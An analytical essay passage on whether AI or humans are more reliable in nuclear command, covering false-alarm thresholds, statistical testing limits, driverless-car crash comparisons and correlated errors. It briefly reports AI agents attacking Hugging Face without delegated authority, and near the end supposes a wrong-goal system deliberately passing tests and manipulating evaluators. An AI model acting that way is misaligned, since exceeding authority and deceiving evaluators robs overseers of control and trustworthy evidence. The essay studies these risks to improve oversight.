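Slovic and Lin, like Keating, think the danger comes from people acting on AI output. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) asks what human control can mean if officials depend on AI-generated assessments, or if events move so fast that officials need AI to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* also warns of false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Singer agrees with much of this,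 and adds that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, there was time for the worst early proposals to lose support.

The agent incidents don't fit clearly on either side of this dispute. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone delegating the attack to them, and no person carried it out on their advice. Leaders' reluctance to hand over authority is reassuring only while systems stay within the authority they have, and whether a superintelligence would do so is in question.

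None of the military cases gives an error rate for a person alone or a machine alone. Investigators were nearly always looking at a person working with a machine, and that combination can become less reliable when one of the two improves. Suppose a warning system is wrong in 2% of cases, often enough that its operator stays alert and catches 90% of the mistakes. Errors then get past the operator in 0.2% of cases. A new version is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, but the operator comes to trust it and catches just 20% of its mistakes, so errors now get through in 0.4% of cases. Engineers who tested only the software would see its error rate fall by three quarters and miss the doubling in errors that got past the operator.

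## What a fair comparison of reliability would require

A fair comparison of people and machines must first specify whether it is testing an officer, a program, or an officer using a program, because better software can make a command post less safe. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence collected under those conditions. Many arguments about leaders and AI skip all of this and compare a president's worst evening with a model's test score, or a chatbot's blunder with Petrov's correct judgment that a missile warning was false.

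### The two errors of command

A nuclear command system can launch when it should not, and it can fail to act on a valid order. American weapons engineers use the term "always/never" for the goal that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Each post in the chain has its own form of the two errors. An officer watching the sensors can report a false alarm as an attack or dismiss a real one. A missile crew can obey a forged order or fail to carry out an authentic one.

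A crew can follow its rules correctly and still contribute to a disaster, for example by carrying out an authentic order from a president who has mistaken a false alarm for an attack. Petrov, by contrast, broke protocol and was right. Testers therefore have to decide in advance whether they are scoring the procedure or the outcome. Pan and colleagues would score both. They count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system recognises that it can't support a conclusion and refers the case to a person. In a missile warning, such referrals need a deadline, because they are useless once the missiles have arrived.

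Reducing false alarms can increase missed attacks, and vice versa. Suppose a warning system turns its sensor data into a score and reports an attack whenever the score passes a threshold. The score averages 0 when there is no attack and 3 when there is one. In both cases, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | False alarms reported as attacks | Real attacks dismissed |
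|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% |

Moving the threshold from 2 to 3 cuts the share of false alarms let through by a factor of about 17 and triples the share of real attacks dismissed, but the system is no better at telling the two apart. By contrast, if better sensors raised the average score of a real attack to 5, a threshold of 3 would still let through 0.1% of false alarms but would dismiss only 2.3% of attacks.

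A model that launches less often than people in a war game may have better judgment, or it may just have a higher threshold for launching. To find out, researchers can ask people and models to rate their confidence in each alarm, choose thresholds that give both the same rate of false reports, and then compare how many attacks each would dismiss. The simulations in which language models escalated or held back mostly measured only one side of the trade-off between false reports and dismissed attacks.

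How reliable a system needs to be also depends on how much authority it has. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. Someone reviewing an assistant's work can catch some of the failures, provided they still check it.

### How many alarms a test needs

By the rule of three, a decision-maker must face about 3,000 representative false alarms without wrongly reporting any to show, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million false alarms. A single error raises the first figure to about 4,700.

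One wrongful launch per 1,000 signals is far too high a rate for a machine with authority to launch. American officers dealt with about 143 signals a year between 1977 and 1983. If a machine had judged all of them at that rate, it would have started a war by mistake about every seven years. At one per million, the chance of a wrongful launch would be about 1.4% per century.

Real alarms are too infrequent to rely on, since at 143 a year it would take 21 years to collect 3,000 and 21,000 years to collect 3 million. Simulated alarms would be quicker. A team of officers spending eight minutes on each would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, for 3,000 alarms and about 200 years of full-time work for 3 million. A thousand copies of a model, each spending a minute on an alarm, could finish 3 million in 50 hours. Defenders of AI command are right that software is easier to test than people in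 this respect.

But the alarms have to be representative. Suppose a simulator produces the 3 million alarms by varying 300 kinds, such as a moonrise, a failed chip or a research rocket. If the machine handles every alarm correctly, and the 300 kinds are a fair sample of everything that might happen, engineers can conclude only that it would fail on fewer than about 1% of new kinds. Simulating more moonrises doesn't improve that figure. The alarms that nearly caused trouble in the past were mostly of kinds nobody had thought to simulate.

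### Why testing alone cannot certify extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual requirement for a critical system in an airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

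Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), how long engineers would have to test software to confirm that it fails only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every 10 billion hours. Their list of life-critical uses included arming nuclear warheads. One copy under test would run for more than a million years before its first expected failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would need 114 years, and a single failure would still be very weak evidence of the true failure rate.

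Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely. Their aircraft software receives ten inputs a second, so it has 36,000 chances to fail in each hour of flight. If it received one input a day instead, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Nuclear warning alarms that reach officers every two or three days come close to this slow case. But Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also establish whether each answer was correct, which can take much longer than producing it. This is easy for a simulated moonrise, but experts may not agree on the right answer for an ambiguous launch during a political crisis.

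Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test should lead someone to believe. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, and a program then runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. By the same reasoning, a machine that has judged 3,000 alarms without error has an even chance of judging the next 3,000 correctly, and about a 3% chance of judging the next 100,000 correctly. A starting belief of "no idea" is hard to express mathematically, and other starting beliefs give somewhat different numbers. Littlewood and Strigini argue that no reasonable starting belief closes a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability people require and the reliability they can test.

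Fixing faults as they appear also has limits, because further gains in reliability take more and more testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command-and-control program. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, its estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, less than a fourfold gain, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. Engineers find and fix the faults that show up often first, which leaves the ones that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

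A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume the old test results still hold for the repaired program. Pan and colleagues apply the same rule to AI systems, saying that developers who change the model, the prompt or a tool have to retest whatever the change might affect. A government that installed each new model as it came out would have a shorter track record to rely on after every change.

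### What design evidence can add

Besides driving lorries over a bridge to test it, engineers judge it by the theory behind its design, its simplicity, its similarity to bridges that have stood, and its spare strength. Littlewood and Strigini examined the equivalents for software and found that each one helps, though less than it does for bridges. Software engineers can't build in spare strength in the same way, for example, because a program that handles 100 missile tracks may still fail on 50 of them in an unusual order, whereas a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50.

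A maker's good record is also evidence that its next system will be reliable. After ten successful systems in ten attempts, Laplace's formula puts the chance that the next one falls short at 1/12, or about 8%. No company has shown that even one of its language models meets a standard fit for nuclear command.

Mathematical proof can give much stronger assurance, but only for the cases that a program's formal description covers. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought there were no problems for which proof could give practically complete assurance. Engineers have since verified some serious programs, including the operating-system kernel seL4. Johnson and Butler explain in *Design for Validation* that for such proofs to succeed, designers have to build the system for proof from the start and keep the number of interacting parts low. A language model has billions of numbers that nobody chose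 individually, and it has no formal description of good advice to a president.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining the different kinds of evidence, but expected only a modest gain. They thought it better to design systems that don't depend on complicated software being extremely reliable. Under British guidance for nuclear power stations at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safeguards. A government could adopt the same rule for a language model that assesses warnings, though a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would be a generous assumption for any current model.

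Holding a machine to one failure in a billion is unfair if the person it replaces fails once in a hundred. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where human error is common enough that a moderately reliable robot could still save lives. In nuclear command, the human failure rate is hard to establish because no leader with nuclear weapons has ever had to respond to a confirmed nuclear attack.

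### The comparison that driving makes possible

Driving is one field in which researchers have compared human and machine reliability in the real world, over enormous distances. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, started from the human record. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would have to drive its driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse than human drivers. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the death rate.

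Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so at RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives only about 4 million miles. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about crashes and injuries long before they know much about deaths.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has supplied most of the evidence. Its peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and compares eleven types of crash with human rates drawn from state records of miles driven and police-reported crashes. According to Human Progress, the study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers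 would have had roughly 120 crashes over the same distance, which is plenty for a comparison, but they would have been expected to cause less than one death.

Newer figures also favor Waymo. Quartz (2026) reported in July that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found 81% fewer injury crashes in its own comparison, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). That result is more useful than another set of figures from Waymo, because a company has reason to choose a flattering benchmark.

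Even so, the size of the advantage depends on how researchers match the two sides. The institute found that autonomous vehicles had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and Streetsblog USA suggests that the gap may partly reflect differences in which crashes count as reportable to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study that used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, the study found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids. The comparison with the newest cars is fairer, and its equivalent in nuclear command would compare a machine with officers who have good software rather than equipment from 1979.

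Death rates remain hard to measure. Over 220 million miles, a fleet as deadly as the average American driver of 2013 would have had a 9% chance of causing no deaths. Waymo leaves Atlanta out of its city comparisons because it hasn't driven enough miles there. Its cars also keep to city streets that the company has already mapped, so the figures don't show how they would do on an icy mountain road.

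Pan and colleagues show how misleading counts of self-driving incidents would be without mileage. Between December 2017 and November 2019, companies testing cars in California had to report each time a car left its self-driving mode. Waymo reported 224 such events and its rival Zoox reported 58, but Waymo had driven so much further that its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Lists of nuclear near misses and AI incidents mostly lack any equivalent of mileage, so their counts can't be converted into rates.

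Researchers who lack mileage data can still compare kinds of failure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless cars by calculating the share of crashes that falls into each type, which doesn't measure how often the cars crash. Historians and engineers could do something similar with alarms, and find out whether software and people make mistakes on the same ones.

Driving allows a real comparison because crashes are frequent, most are minor, and similar situations recur every day. People and machines drive on the same streets in the same week, and it is easy to tell whether there was a crash. Nuclear command has none of these advantages. No country has launched nuclear weapons on a false warning, no nuclear power has suffered a nuclear attack, and each serious crisis has differed from the last. Car companies could also begin testing with a person behind the wheel and learn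 from small mistakes, but a government can't test a machine by letting it launch missiles.

### When two checkers fail together

A fair comparison has to be between groups, because nobody proposes that one officer or one program should guard against nuclear war alone. If two checkers each mistake 1% of false alarms for real attacks and err independently, both will be wrong on 0.01% of false alarms. If half of each one's errors share a cause, much as with the closely linked operators in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, both will be wrong on about 0.5%. Adding more checkers with the same weakness won't bring the rate below 0.5%.

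Checkers can make the same mistakes without colluding or sharing a manual, because some cases are hard for all of them. If 2% of false alarms are hard to recognise, and every checker gets half of these wrong and all the others right, each checker errs on 1% of false alarms. Two checkers who decide each hard case independently will both be wrong on a quarter of the hard ones, or 0.5% of all false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini give this shared difficulty as one reason why programs written by different teams fail together.

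An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, confirmed that separately written programs do not fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If they had failed independently, any two would have failed together about once in two million inputs. Joint failures were so much more common that the experimenters could reject independence with 99% confidence. Using separate versions still helped, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

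Engineers can easily overlook shared failures. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a joint failure would occur about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher, engineers could test for a century and probably not see one.

The two-person rule, which stops anybody from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, protects against errors that two people are unlikely to make at once. If one officer in 10,000 would try to fire without orders, the probability that two such officers share a shift by chance is 1 in 100 million. The rule gives much less protection when both officers receive the same false information or the same authentic but mistaken order, because they have trained for years to respond to it in the same way. Like the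 agreement rule aboard B-59, the two-person rule also makes it more likely that someone will block a valid order. In the United States, no second person has to agree to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons, even though a mistake at that point would do the most harm.

Still, people with the same training don't all think alike. The insurance underwriters who set very different premiums for the same customer were a problem for their employer, but their differences would have helped if they had been checking the same work, because one might have caught what the other missed. When Penkovsky's warning signal came, one officer reported it and the other did not. Armed forces work hard to remove this kind of variation from their crews, but they may want to keep some of it among the people who judge alarms.

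Copies of one model are at the other extreme, because they share any fault in what the model learned. Pan and colleagues report recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' individual success rates. They add that an agent that only reprocesses what another agent passed to it contributes no new evidence and may lose some.

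Buying models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, a government that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will get fewer errors, but the second model will catch a smaller share of the errors the first still makes. The study used exam questions and job applications, so the 60% can't be substituted for the shared half in the example above, and nobody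 has published the equivalent figure for missile warnings.

A person and a machine may well make a better pair than two people or two machines, since they probably make mistakes for different reasons. If each errs on 1% of false alarms and only a tenth of those errors have a shared cause, both will be wrong on about 0.11% of false alarms. The advantage disappears if the officer reads the machine's answer first and adopts it. To preserve it, officers would have to record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, which takes time they may not have.

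### A test that researchers could run

Separate studies already contain most of what a fair comparison needs. Lamparth's team recruited 48 groups of experts for a war game. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, rewrote each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were. A better study would put expert teams, models and mixed teams through the same simulated alarms, with the same information and the same eight minutes. The experts should have modern software that contains no language model, and the researchers should use the same version of each model throughout the study.

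Researchers could base the alarms on historical cases, but they would have to disguise them, since every expert knows the story of Petrov and every language model has been trained on it. They would add kinds of cases that no participant had trained on, written by people who had built none of the systems. They would repeat some alarms weeks later with new names and times, to measure how often each team or model gave a different answer. All of this should run on computers with no connection to the live warning network, because in 1979 a training scenario appeared on NORAD's live warning displays as a Soviet missile attack.

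The study would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 judgments from each group. If 48 teams judged 48 alarms each, they would produce 2,304 judgments, and at eight minutes per alarm, each team would need about six and a half hours. Researchers would need somewhat more judgments in practice because those made by the same team aren't independent, although giving every group the same alarms would reduce the number.

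Measuring the second error is harder. If half the alarms were attacks, participants would soon learn to expect them, and the test would no longer resemble a job in which almost every alarm is false. If only two of each team's 48 alarms were attacks, the human teams would face 96 attacks in all. Even if they recognised every one, the true rate of dismissed attacks could be as high as 3%.

Hostile inputs need separate tests. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of theirs, and random sampling would almost never have found the ring trick that beat KataGo. A study of command should employ people whose only job is to fool both the human teams and the models, with forged messages, spoofed sensor data or instructions hidden in a report. It should measure how long these attackers needed to find a reliable trick, and whether the trick also worked on the other groups. This is more useful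 than a failure rate, because an attacker repeats whatever works.

The scoring has to reflect how bad each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues gave violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on severity, which is reasonable for airline refunds but would be dangerous in nuclear command. Suppose that in 1,000 alarms one system needlessly wakes a general 100 times, and another needlessly recommends a launch once. With weights of 0.25 and 1 for these failures, the expected harm per alarm would be 0.025 for the first system and 0.001 for the second, so the second would look 25 times safer. Researchers should publish the number of failures at each level of severity and set a limit on the most severe failures that applies however well the system does elsewhere.

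A study like this could show whether today's models mistake more false alarms for attacks than officers do, whether both misjudge the same alarms, and whether a mixed team does better than either. It could not show that anyone's error rate was as low as 1 in a million, because the human teams would never judge enough alarms. It also could not show how a particular president would act after reading the team's advice. Nobody in the study would be afraid of dying, and both people and models would recognize, or at least guess, that they were being tested.

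Systems more capable than their testers would be even harder to test. The testers might be unable to write alarms that would challenge such a system. When its answer differed from the experts', they couldn't always tell which was wrong, so they might mark good judgment as error or clever manipulation as good judgment. Testers can score a chess program that plays far better than they do because the rules decide who has won, but in a simulated crisis the people who wrote it have to judge the response themselves.

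A system with the wrong goal might also pass a test on purpose. Suppose a system with the right goal always passes, and overseers believe there is a 10% chance that their system's goal is wrong. If the test would expose a system with the wrong goal 90% of the time, a pass lowers their estimate to about 1%. If the system is capable enough that the test would expose it only 1% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.9%.
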